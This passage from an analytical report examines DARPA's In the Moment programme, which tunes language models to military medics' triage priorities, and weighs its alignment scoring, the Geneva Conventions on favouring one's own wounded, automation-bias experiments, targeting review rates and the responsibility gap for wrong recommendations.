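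The measure of success is alignment accuracy, the share of cases in which the model picks the decision whose label matches its target. The table shows the average for high and low targets.

| Study | Model | No target | With target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Falcon 7B | 50% | 48% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 50% | 75% |
| Hu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 50% | 83% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 50% | 85% |
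| *ALIGN* | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 66% |
| *ALIGN* | Llama 3.3 70B | 49% | 74% |
| *ALIGN* | Mistral 7B, later version | 50% | 75% |
| *ALIGN* | Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 75% |

The 50% in the baseline column is almost automatic and does not mean that the models were guessing. A model without a target gives the same answer whether the researchers score it against "high" or "low", so with two options it matches one target and misses the other. The gain from 50% to 75% or 85% shows that models can follow the instruction, but not that their decisions improved.

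*ALIGN*, Kitware's 2025 software, lets a user load a scenario, pick a model and an attribute setting, and compare two results side by side. The later Mistral model gave the results in the example of the thief and the person who tried to stop him, in which the moral desert setting reversed the order of treatment. Across all the moral desert cases, that model matched its target 83% of the time, or in 20 of 24 answers if each scenario counts once for each direction.

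These figures were lower than the best ones from 2024 partly because *ALIGN* asked each question only once. The number of cases is also small. Protocol focus has three scenarios and allows six answers, so a single answer makes the difference between 83% and a perfect score. The larger version of Kaleido, a model other researchers built specifically to judge how human values apply to a situation, did best overall, with 83%, but scored only 50% on fairness.

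In their larger set, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched high targets 88% of the time but low targets only 22% when it answered directly. Their method, which has the model list the relevant factors and weigh them before it chooses, raised these rates to about 91% and 68%. Low targets may be harder to match because the low end of several attributes is unattractive. Low fairness, for instance, means favouritism, which developers train commercial models to avoid. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably follow such settings more reliably.

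The models also generate reasons for their choices, and the reasons change with the setting. In another of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, an ambulance has room for one patient. The crew has already loaded an armed robber when they learn that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. With Llama 2 set to high continuing care, its output was to keep the robber on board, with the explanation that judging a patient's worthiness by their actions was not appropriate. In the thief's case, the explanation under a different setting used the opposite principle. A medic who read only one of these explanations could easily mistake it for the software's general policy.

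### Choosing the nearest option

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Kitware method that uses the language model only to rate each option on each attribute from 0 to 1. The model first sees five similar examples with known ratings, and it writes a reason before each rating. The software can average the ratings from several attempts. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then selects the option whose ratings are closest to the target.

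In the medic's case, suppose the target is 0.2 for merit (caring little about who is to blame) and 0.8 for affiliation (caring a lot about one's own unit). The model rates "soldier first" at 0.6 and 0.9, and "captive first" at 0.3 and 0.1. These numbers are invented. The distances are:

Soldier first: √((0.6 − 0.2)² + (0.9 − 0.8)²) ≈ 0.41

Captive first: √((0.3 − 0.2)² + (0.1 − 0.8)²) ≈ 0.71

The soldier's option is closer, so he gets the place. If the target for affiliation were 0.2, the soldier's distance would be about 0.81 and the captive's about 0.14, so the captive would get the place.

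This is easier to inspect than a prompt, since anyone can see the ratings and redo the sum. It is also easy to see that the calculation leaves out both men's wounds. The model read about the wounds, and they may have influenced its ratings, but the formula doesn't require that. If the captive had a sprained wrist instead of a chest wound and the ratings stayed the same, the result would be the same too. Designers could add medical urgency as a third attribute, but the code would then weigh it against unit loyalty, and a strong enough loyalty setting could still outweigh the urgency of a collapsing lung.

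Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from Reddit and on ratings of chatbot answers, so their results are not evidence about triage. But Kitware used a version of the method for the programme's first-phase evaluation, according to *ALIGN System*, the page that accompanies Kitware's code.

### Scoring the match

A toy score, which is not DARPA's, shows which machines do well in such a comparison. The score is one minus the average absolute difference between the medic and the machine across all attributes. The medic is at 0.2 for merit and 0.8 for affiliation. One machine is at 0.1 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation, and another is at 0.2 and 0.7.

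First machine: 1 − (0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65

Second machine: 1 − (0.0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.95

The second machine is the closer match, and it scores higher because it favours the medic's own unit much more than the first does.

Cohn and colleagues describe a programme that scores alignment by comparing whole patterns of choices. The team had first compared single numbers, but alignment scores then bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of a possible 1, even for software whose decisions the researchers had designed to match the target ideally. Averages also hide differences, since a medic who always takes the middle course and a machine that swings between the two extremes can both average 0.5.

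The replacement is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the patrol example. If P is the medic's distribution of choices, Q is the machine's, and M is an equal mixture of the two, then:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

With entropy in bits, the result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Suppose that a medic favours comrades in 80% of the test cases and a machine does so in 60%. The mixture is 70%, and the divergence is:

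H(0.7) − ½ [H(0.8) + H(0.6)] ≈ 0.881 − 0.846 = 0.035 bits

The divergence measures how much a single choice would reveal, on average, about whether the medic or the machine made it. Subtracting it from one is a natural way to turn it into a score, which here is about 0.97. The medic and the machine must differ in at least one case in five, even though a score that high sounds like near-perfect agreement.

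Comparing distributions also doesn't show which cases produced which choices. Suppose a medic favours comrades only when both casualties are equally hurt, which is half of the test cases, and a machine favours them only in the other half, where the stranger is worse hurt. The two would disagree in every case, but their distributions would match and the machine would get a perfect score.

A later version of the method should reduce this problem. Cohn and colleagues had a larger group answer the same probes and worked out how likely people with a given attribute level were to make each choice on each probe. They then inferred a new participant's level from that person's answers. This accounts for which choice the participant made on each probe, and it replaces scores that experts had assigned by judgment. The team demonstrated this scoring for volume of life and quality of life (a preference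 for patients likely to function well afterwards), but not for merit or affiliation.

Turek wanted the score to help establish *appropriate* trust in a system, and it can partly do that. A medic who learns that a machine is a poor match knows not to expect familiar choices from it, but a good match shows only that the machine tends to make the same choices as the medic, including bad ones.

### The four attributes tested on military medics

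The evaluation team used a shorter, more military list than the 2024 dataset did. The list has the four tendencies described earlier, which the team calls merit focus (blame for what happened), affiliation focus (membership in the medic's own unit), personal safety, and search or stay.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and report results for 64 of the 75. The aligned models matched their targets significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes. They also did better on several pairs of attributes and on four-part profiles taken from real participants. The advantage held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

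Beating the baseline is a weak test, since the baseline was not given the priorities it was supposed to match. A stronger test would compare the aligned model with another medic from the same unit. If that medic matched the participant as well as the model did, the elaborate profile would add little. McVay and colleagues come closest to this test. They report that the gap between aligned and baseline models was larger than the variation in people's own attribute scores, which suggests that the gap was not trivial. Closer matches were also associated with higher trust ratings.

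### Where the law has an answer

The law of armed conflict gives a right answer to some of the choices these attributes describe, even though DARPA's "difficult" decisions are supposed to have none. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first. Article 10 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, covers wounded civilians as well as soldiers. It requires that they receive the care their condition calls for, as fully and quickly as practicable, and permits no distinction among them except on medical grounds. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 12 is the stronger authority for an American medic. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the rule in Article 10 as customary law, which would bind every state.

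Merit focus fails under both articles. The captive may have fired the shot that shattered the soldier's leg, and that has no bearing on who needs the helicopter more. (The thief was a civilian at an ordinary crime scene, so neither treaty applies to him.)

Affiliation focus also fails whenever the wounds differ in urgency. If they are equally urgent, the two articles may lead to different results. Article 12 gives no medical reason to prefer either casualty. It forbids adverse distinction by nationality, so a medic cannot pass over the captive for being foreign, but it is less clear whether a medic may choose a friend over a soldier from another company in the same army. Article 10 seems to forbid that too, because friendship is not a medical ground. A medic who follows Article 10 would need a neutral way to break the tie, such as treating whoever arrived first.

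Personal safety is different because it concerns the medic. Neither article requires a medic to run across open ground under fire, and the word "practicable" in Article 10 allows the medic to take danger into account. The medic may also search the captive for a grenade before leaning over him. But the medic may not accept a risk for a comrade and refuse the same risk for an enemy because he is an enemy. A single setting for personal safety could not separate legitimate caution from this kind of discrimination unless the test scenarios included casualties from both sides.

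Whether to search or stay is mostly a medical judgment about who is more likely to die without help, the patient in front of the medic or an unseen one. The same is largely true of risk aversion and utilitarianism in the 2024 dataset. Continuing care is acceptable if moving on would endanger the current patient, but loyalty to the first patient is not an urgent medical reason to stay when someone else is bleeding to death. The high end of the fairness scale matches the law. The dataset nevertheless counts the low end, which includes favouring one's own group, as an equally valid target, so a model that refused to show favouritism would lose points.

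Medical ethics supports the same conclusion as the law. The World Medical Association holds that medical ethics is the same in armed conflict as in peacetime, and the German doctors in the interviews mentioned earlier all rejected social criteria for triage. Most of McVay and colleagues' participants, though, were combat medics, who have less medical training than doctors and usually live and fight alongside the people they treat, so it would be no surprise if many of them scored high on affiliation. A medical school or an army could learn something useful about its training from a high score, but the score would not make the preference lawful.

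### The case for one's own soldiers

Some people defend the preference on grounds of military necessity, arguing that soldiers who can fight again should be treated first. This argument is stronger if their return would protect everyone behind them, including the other wounded. But it is hard to reconcile with Article 12. If an army has to abandon wounded people to the enemy, the article requires it to leave medical staff with them "as far as military considerations permit". The sentence about the order of treatment has no such exception, which suggests that the drafters left it out on purpose.

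Another argument is that an army owes special care to its own people because it sent them into danger and promised to look after them. Comrades also have obligations to each other that they do not have to strangers, much as parents have to their children. Many people find this convincing in ordinary life, where a parent who pulls their own child from a river first has done nothing wrong. But the obligation may apply mainly at an earlier stage, when the army decides how many helicopters and surgeons to provide. The army also has obligations to the captive, because it has disarmed him and cut him off from his own medics, leaving nobody else to treat him.

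The third consideration is morale, since soldiers may take greater risks if they know their side will treat them first. This is partly an empirical claim, and the same policy could also endanger them. Captured soldiers depend on enemy medics following the rule, and an army that openly ranks its own wounded first gives the other side an excuse to do the same.

The morale argument probably has some force in a long war, and the argument from obligation has more. Neither justifies treating the medic's comrade, whose tourniquet is holding, before a man who is struggling to breathe.

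### Measuring a preference and building it in

A defender of In the Moment can reply that the researchers measure unit loyalty because medics have it, that an army has to study a bias to correct it, and that nobody has proposed fielding a tablet that acts on that loyalty. Kitware's code page describes the work as academic research and warns that relying on the models for medical decisions may pose risks because of their errors and biases. DARPA classes the related 2025 research call as fundamental research.

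That reply is fair about the experiments. None of the published material shows a military unit using software set to favour its own wounded. But the programme's stated aims go beyond measurement. In 2023 DARPA said that the technology, if it succeeded, would inform future operational systems, and Turek expected it to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that a person could override. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the goal as algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently, particularly in battlefield triage. McVay and colleagues list "emergency back-up or force multiplier" among possible uses in military medicine.

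DARPA also appointed legal and ethical advisers at the start, and they may well object to a loyalty setting before anything reaches a medic. They would have good reason to, because the methods that Adams et al. and Cohn et al. describe do not distinguish lawful from unlawful attributes. The same code that matches a medic's tolerance for risk can match the medic's preference for comrades.

Designers could build this distinction into the software by having it rank casualties by medical urgency alone, then use a medic's personal profile only for decisions that medical criteria don't settle, such as whether to search for more casualties. The software would give no weight to merit or affiliation. This would fit DARPA's definition of an attribute as something separate from medical competence. Someone would still have to choose whether to rank casualties by the danger they are in or by how much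 they would benefit from treatment. The captive would come first by either measure, provided that the helicopter can get him to a surgeon in time.

This would lower the alignment score. Compared with the medic at 0.2 and 0.8, a tablet with both settings at zero scores 1 − (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.50 on the toy scale, less than either of the other two machines. An army that chose software by how well it matched this medic would buy the machine that scores 0.95, which puts the soldier with the shattered leg on the helicopter.

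## When people follow, overrule or hand over to the machine

How much a human reviewer improves on a machine's recommendations depends on how often the two disagree and which is right when they do. A medic who favours comrades probably won't object to a tablet whose recommendations also favour them, but a medic from another unit might.

### When a reviewer improves the result

Suppose that a machine's recommendation is right with probability a. A reviewer keeps right recommendations with probability c and corrects wrong ones with probability d. The share of decisions that end up right is then:

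ac + (1 − a)d

If the machine makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 90% of the time, 900 are right. A reviewer who accepts 95% of those accepts 855 and wrongly overrules 45. The total number of correct decisions is then 855 plus however many of the 100 wrong recommendations the reviewer corrects.

| Share of errors corrected | Right recommendations kept | Errors corrected | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
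| No review | 900 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 30% | 855 | 30 | 88.5% |
| 45% | 855 | 45 | 90.0% |
| 60% | 855 | 60 | 91.5% |

A reviewer who corrects 30% of the errors can point to 30 good catches, but the unit would have done better without review. To break even, the reviewer would have to correct a share d = a(1 − c) / (1 − a) of the errors, which is 45% here.

The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. A machine that is 99% accurate makes only 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer who still overturns 5% of the correct ones would add about 50 errors, so accuracy would fall to about 95% even if that reviewer corrected all 10 of the machine's errors.

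The formula assumes that each recommendation is either right or wrong, that all mistakes are equally serious, and that reviewing takes no time. The second assumption is often false. If the 30 corrected errors would have been strikes on civilian lorries, and the 45 spoiled recommendations were for strikes on launchers that the unit can find again tomorrow, the review was well worth doing. When two casualties are equally hurt, there may be no right choice between them, and then a has no value to put into the formula.

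A reviewer can also ignore the machine. With only two options, someone who never looks at the tablet and is right 80% of the time has a c and a d of 0.80, assuming that the cases the machine gets wrong are no harder for people. The final decisions are then right 80% of the time, however good the machine is. In an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers who observed people making lethal-force decisions in realistic simulations suggest that users may sometimes ignore the output, although most people who study these systems assume that users give it at least some weight.

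Matching the machine to its reviewer creates a different problem, because the two may share a bias. If both favour comrades in the same cases, the reviewer will approve the recommendations that most need correcting, and d for those errors will be close to zero. A medic with different habits would be a better check on the tablet, even though the two would agree less often.

### Too much trust and too little

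Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, and it lowers d. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's output when the evidence favours relying on it, which lowers c.

Military accidents illustrate both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people. An automated aid had made an error, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite case, the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

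Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A watch officer who sends a patrol because of a false report from the software makes an error of commission. The officer makes an error of omission if the software misses a launcher under netting and he or she never asks for another look. Experiments mostly measure commission, because it is easier to show people a wrong answer than to study what they do when nothing appears.

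Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some features hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

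People's willingness to switch after AI advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of switching was 20% at the lowest level of background, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The estimate for the top level is less certain than the rest because few participants had that much background, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

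A switch can also be a correction, since the count includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is hardly better than guessing between friendly and hostile. For someone that unsure, changing an answer on the advice of a well-tested system is reasonable.

### Cadets and the public

The 2026 study looked at mistakes more directly. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide.

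Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and several other differences.

The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. If both groups did as well in the timed rounds, then after wrong advice about 69% of the cadets' final answers were right (77 minus 8) and about 34% of the public's (52 minus 18). This is only a rough estimate of d, because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that most of the cadets' advantage as reviewers came from knowing what the aircraft looked like. An army that wants better reviewers might gain more by teaching them about launchers than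 about AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the lower error rate, but say their study cannot prove it. Their statistics give this explanation little support, because AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once they controlled for group. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the public did. ChatGPT came out during those three years, and many people learned from it that a machine can write fluently and still be wrong.

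The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to use because the trial counts suggest that it includes trials in which a person's first answer already agreed with the correct advice, leaving nothing to change.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to the evidence. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Relying on a label helps only if the label is accurate, and an analyst who uses an accredited image model has to take the accreditation on trust because NGA has not published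 its pass mark.

Reviewers of a real system may do worse than these cadets for another reason. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Users of a system that is right 99 times in a row get little practice in doubting it. Raising a could therefore lower d, but the formula treats the two as independent.

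### Approving strikes

Soldiers who have to approve a strike may be more inclined to distrust the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of harm to civilians and their property.

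*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) appears to describe the same research, which Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. This gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. His main complaint is that lawyers and ethicists have assumed, without testing it, that automation bias affects targeting.

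He is right about that, but it is less clear that the participants' distrust was undue. If the machine was less reliable than the officers, approving fewer strikes on its recommendation was good judgment, and when a strike would kill many civilians, wrongly approving it does more harm than being cautious. The gap's disappearance also doesn't show that detail improved the decisions, because a detailed but mistaken recommendation could also win more approvals than a vague one. To find out, researchers would have to include strikes that a careful reader ought to refuse and count how many were approved.

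The Israeli results and the West Point results can both be true. People may be far more cautious when approving a strike than when changing an answer about a picture of an aircraft, which kills nobody. Neither study reproduces weeks of work under fire. Early press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data on suspected combatants, claimed that operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong. Citing later journalism, they attribute how the system was used to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, the important choice came before any individual review, when someone set the confidence level the system had to meet.

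### Intelligence analysts

None of these experiments had working intelligence analysts judge a written assessment. The algorithm in the West Point study only labelled aircraft, although Defense One described the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". A paragraph from a language model comes with reasons and sources, and people may find it more persuasive than a label, or easier to fault.

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, expects generative AI to be more persuasive. She warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Analysts who share such work could spread a false sense of understanding. The short research note contains no measurements, but her argument fits what is known about fluent text.

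Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment. They would take a closed case whose outcome is known, such as a military exercise that looked like preparation for an attack, and give analysts machine-written drafts with planted errors. Some drafts would cite a source that does not support the claim beside it, and others would leave out the report announcing the exercise. Counting how many errors of each kind analysts caught would give a value for d, which would probably be much lower for the missing report because nothing on the page would look wrong. A control group would write its own assessments from the same documents. The agencies may have run such tests in secret, and if so, they could publish the error rates without revealing sources.

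### Handing over to a machine that chooses alike

Someone who delegates decisions to a machine no longer checks each recommendation, so their reasons for trusting it matter more. DARPA's In the Moment programme tested whether medics are more willing to delegate to software whose choices reflect their own priorities.

McVay and colleagues measured the attributes of 64 military medical personnel, then showed them the decisions of several machines. One machine had settings close to the participant's own, one had settings far from them, and the baseline machine had no target. Participants rated their trust in each machine and tended to trust those more closely aligned with them. The correlation was modest, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations, so alignment accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

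Alignment also predicted which machine people preferred to delegate to. Each step up the alignment scale multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned machine over the baseline by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance of preferring it to about 73%. The slides do not specify how large a step is, so the figure is hard to compare with results from other studies. They also report that "delegators" chose the aligned machine over the baseline in 85% of forced choices, but do not state how many of the 64 counted as delegators.

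In a forced choice, a medic has to pick one of the machines, even if they would never hand triage to either. The 85% therefore shows which machine people prefer, but not whether they would delegate at all. It also doesn't show that the aligned machine decides well, since people may prefer a machine that shares their faults.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pilot study with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Each participant made triage choices and then saw a scripted decision-maker choose the same way or the opposite way in a similar case. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87. Participants rated their trust but did not choose whether to delegate. The result is a reason for caution, because agreeing with untrained people is no evidence that a decision-maker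 is good at triage.

The same study varied whether participants saw an explanation, could open one with a button, or got none. Going without an explanation lowered the odds of higher trust by about 36% among people who disagreed with the machine and by about 10% among those who agreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures don't support Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the machine, since the drop was larger among those who disagreed.

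British researchers extended this work in October 2025 with trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, they first measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's answers and decided whether they would trust it enough to delegate. They learned that the medic was an AI only after the exercise.

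Hiding the AI lets researchers study the effect of shared priorities separately from people's feelings about machines. But it also means the trial can't show whether medics would delegate to software they know is software. The Israeli experiments suggest that knowing could make a large difference. A simple improvement would be to tell half of the participants beforehand and compare the two groups. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results, but it says that more confidence in delegating could mean faster treatment for larger groups and save lives. That follows only if the medic or machine that takes over makes good decisions.

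*Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the contractor Kitware, states that DARPA aims to raise the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% in the programme's first phase to 85%. Kitware cites no DARPA document for these numbers and doesn't explain whether 60% was a goal or a result, so they are best treated as the company's account. The 85% target is unrelated to the 85% figure for forced choices, which measures preference between two machines.

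If DARPA does have such a target, it is a poor measure of success by itself. A developer could reach 85% by making the software's recommendations match its users' opinions or its explanations read more smoothly, without improving any decisions. A more useful target would be how often people delegate when the machine is the better choice and keep the decision when it isn't. But in the hard cases that interest DARPA, nobody can say whether the person or the machine is the better choice.

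### Advice that is right for the wrong reasons

Sometimes the machine's recommendation matches the medic's choice by accident. Suppose the tablet puts the captive first because the comrade's pulse sensor has slipped off and the software has listed him as dead. The medic also wants the captive to go first, taps the name, and never finds out about the sensor. The review formula counts this as a correct recommendation that the reviewer kept, even though the same fault could leave a living man behind on the next flight.

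Many people say they care about how a machine reaches its answer. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 150 people, most of whom preferred AI that reasons like a thoughtful person for military targeting over AI with hidden or unfamiliar reasoning. Respondents were told to assume that all the systems were equally accurate, so they did not have to consider giving up some accuracy to get familiar reasoning, as a unit may have to in practice. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so a medic who reads a sound explanation on the tablet may not be checking how the system reached its recommendation.

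In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated what an AI adviser recommends from the reasons it gives, using everyday dilemmas such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. They first measured what each of 121 online participants valued, then showed them three AI advisers for every dilemma. One recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and gave reasons the participant shared. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option, for instance that a parent who puts family first should take the promotion because the money would support the children.

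When choosing whom to ask, participants picked this last adviser most often, in 40% of cases, compared with around 30% for each of the others. People may like advice that starts from their own concerns and shows them something they had missed. For new tasks, preferences shifted towards the adviser that matched them on both counts, and no adviser was a clear favourite. Participants could also refuse all three, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

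A forced choice leaves out that option to refuse. Every adviser in the study matched the participant in some way, yet more than a third of the time people didn't want any of them to act. The tasks were hypothetical and involved jobs and birthdays, so we can't use the percentages to predict precisely what medics would do. A medic with forty casualties may be more willing to accept help than someone planning a dinner.

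### What changes with use

All of these studies observed people only briefly. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. A medic who carries a tablet for a year will have seen it succeed and fail many times, and c and d will probably change over that year.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how users change with repeated exposure. Users might grow careless, stop reacting to alarms after too many false ones, or learn when to trust the machine. Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring the effect of assistance on the first day separately from the effect of getting used to it. A trial that averages over the whole period could show no benefit when the tool helped at first and did harm later.

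Wang and Baiocchi also propose measuring what happens when people lose the tool. A medic who has relied on a tablet for a year may sort casualties worse when its battery dies than a medic who never had one. Their design would introduce and withdraw the tool at different times for different people, while some people had it throughout and others never did. An army could do this during ordinary training, where it already controls who gets which equipment.

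### A thousand decisions an hour

The formula leaves out the time that reviewing takes. Some Army leaders want a unit to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each. Whitworth, quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), says the number covers both "choosing and dismissing targets", so it does not mean 1,000 strikes.

At 1,000 decisions an hour, a team of 20, the size of the targeting cell at Fort Bragg, can spend 72 seconds on each decision if all 20 do nothing else and no two of them look at the same target. If two people have to check every target, each gets 36 seconds. A single lawyer or commander who must approve every target has 3.6 seconds for each.

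Participants in the aircraft experiments had seven or ten seconds, but they only had to compare three features with a guide. Checking a target can mean opening the image, finding out how old it is, tracing a second report to its source and looking for civilians nearby. If each check takes ten minutes, the team can check 120 of the 1,000 recommendations. The reviewers in the earlier example keep 95% of correct recommendations and fix 60% of wrong ones. They would raise accuracy from 90% to about 90.2% by checking 120 recommendations, compared with 91.5% by checking all 1,000.

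Whoever sets the pace of targeting also decides how much checking each target gets, which matters when somebody has to answer for a mistake. Shereshevsky imagines an AI system that produces 50 targets a day, where people alone might find 100 in a year. At 50 a day, a team of 20 working eight hours would have more than three person-hours for each target. He also worries that this pace could make the total destruction far greater, even if every strike passed a careful legal check. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not attack everything. AI could remove that limit. Shereshevsky presents this argument as theory and has no data for it yet.

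A team that can check only 120 of 1,000 targets should spend most of its time on those where a mistake would kill civilians. It should also pick some at random from the rest, including targets that the software recommended dismissing, because otherwise nobody will learn how often the 880 unchecked recommendations are wrong.

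## Who answers for a wrong recommendation

A targeting team that can check only 120 of every 1,000 recommendations will eventually act on a wrong one. Suppose the two invented cases also end badly. Somebody has turned up the tablet's loyalty setting, and the soldier with the shattered leg ranks first. The medic selects him, and the captive dies before the next flight. At the headquarters, an engineer had raised the detection threshold to reduce false alerts. Snow then hid the launchers, and the software reported that they had left. The commander orders the patrol, and an air-defence crew across the border mistakes it for an attack and shoots the aircraft down.

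Answering for these deaths could mean explaining them, paying compensation, losing a job or going to prison. The same person doesn't have to do all of these, and a government can pay compensation even when no official deserves punishment. The philosophical debate about AI is mostly about blame, which has the strictest conditions.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their argument runs as follows:

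1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns from data can behave in ways that its designers cannot foresee and its users cannot control.
3. When such behaviour causes harm, it is therefore unfair to blame the designers or the users.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer a punishment.
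5. So there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias thought societies would have to give up such machines or accept the responsibility gap. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that fighting justly requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths, so armies should not use a weapon that leaves nobody answerable.

Both were writing about machines that act by themselves. When software only recommends, a person still has to accept the recommendation, so the argument also has to assume that this person could not have recognised the error. A commander with 3.6 seconds for each target probably couldn't, but the medic could, because the man was struggling to breathe a few feet away.

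The second premise also fails to distinguish foreseeing a particular error from foreseeing how often errors will occur. Nobody can tell in advance which launcher alert will be false, but anyone who has read the test results for the detector in the earlier example knows that about 91% of its alerts over open country will be. A commander who orders strikes on those alerts without checking them can foresee wrongful deaths, much like one who fires inaccurate artillery into a town. Sparrow considered this reply and found it unfair, because the more a machine chooses for itself, the less its errors resemble a shell that lands off target. This objection has some force when nobody has measured the machine's error rate, but the commander can still answer for choosing to use the machine without that information.

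Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and many of its obligations can be breached even if no individual soldier is to blame. A state that breaches an obligation owes reparation, but to get it, victims need a court with jurisdiction or a government willing to pay, and they often have neither.

An army can also assign duties before anything goes wrong. One officer has to test the tablet on cases that include captives, and another has to check its settings every month. An officer who skips the test has failed in a duty, whether or not that officer could have foreseen this captive's death. Assigning these duties settles who is responsible in most of the cases where it was unclear. In the rest, everybody did their job and the software still failed. Hospitals have deaths like that too, and the family can deserve an explanation and compensation even if nobody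 deserves punishment.

### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) warns of a different outcome, in which the person blamed had little control over what happened. It compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator, by taking the blame, protects the system and its makers. One of its examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. The crash was due partly to pilot error and partly to a design that gave the crew control at a very bad moment.

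The medic is an obvious candidate to answer for a wrong recommendation. The medic's tap on the screen is recorded with a name and a time, while the decision to include a loyalty setting may have been spread over two years of meetings.

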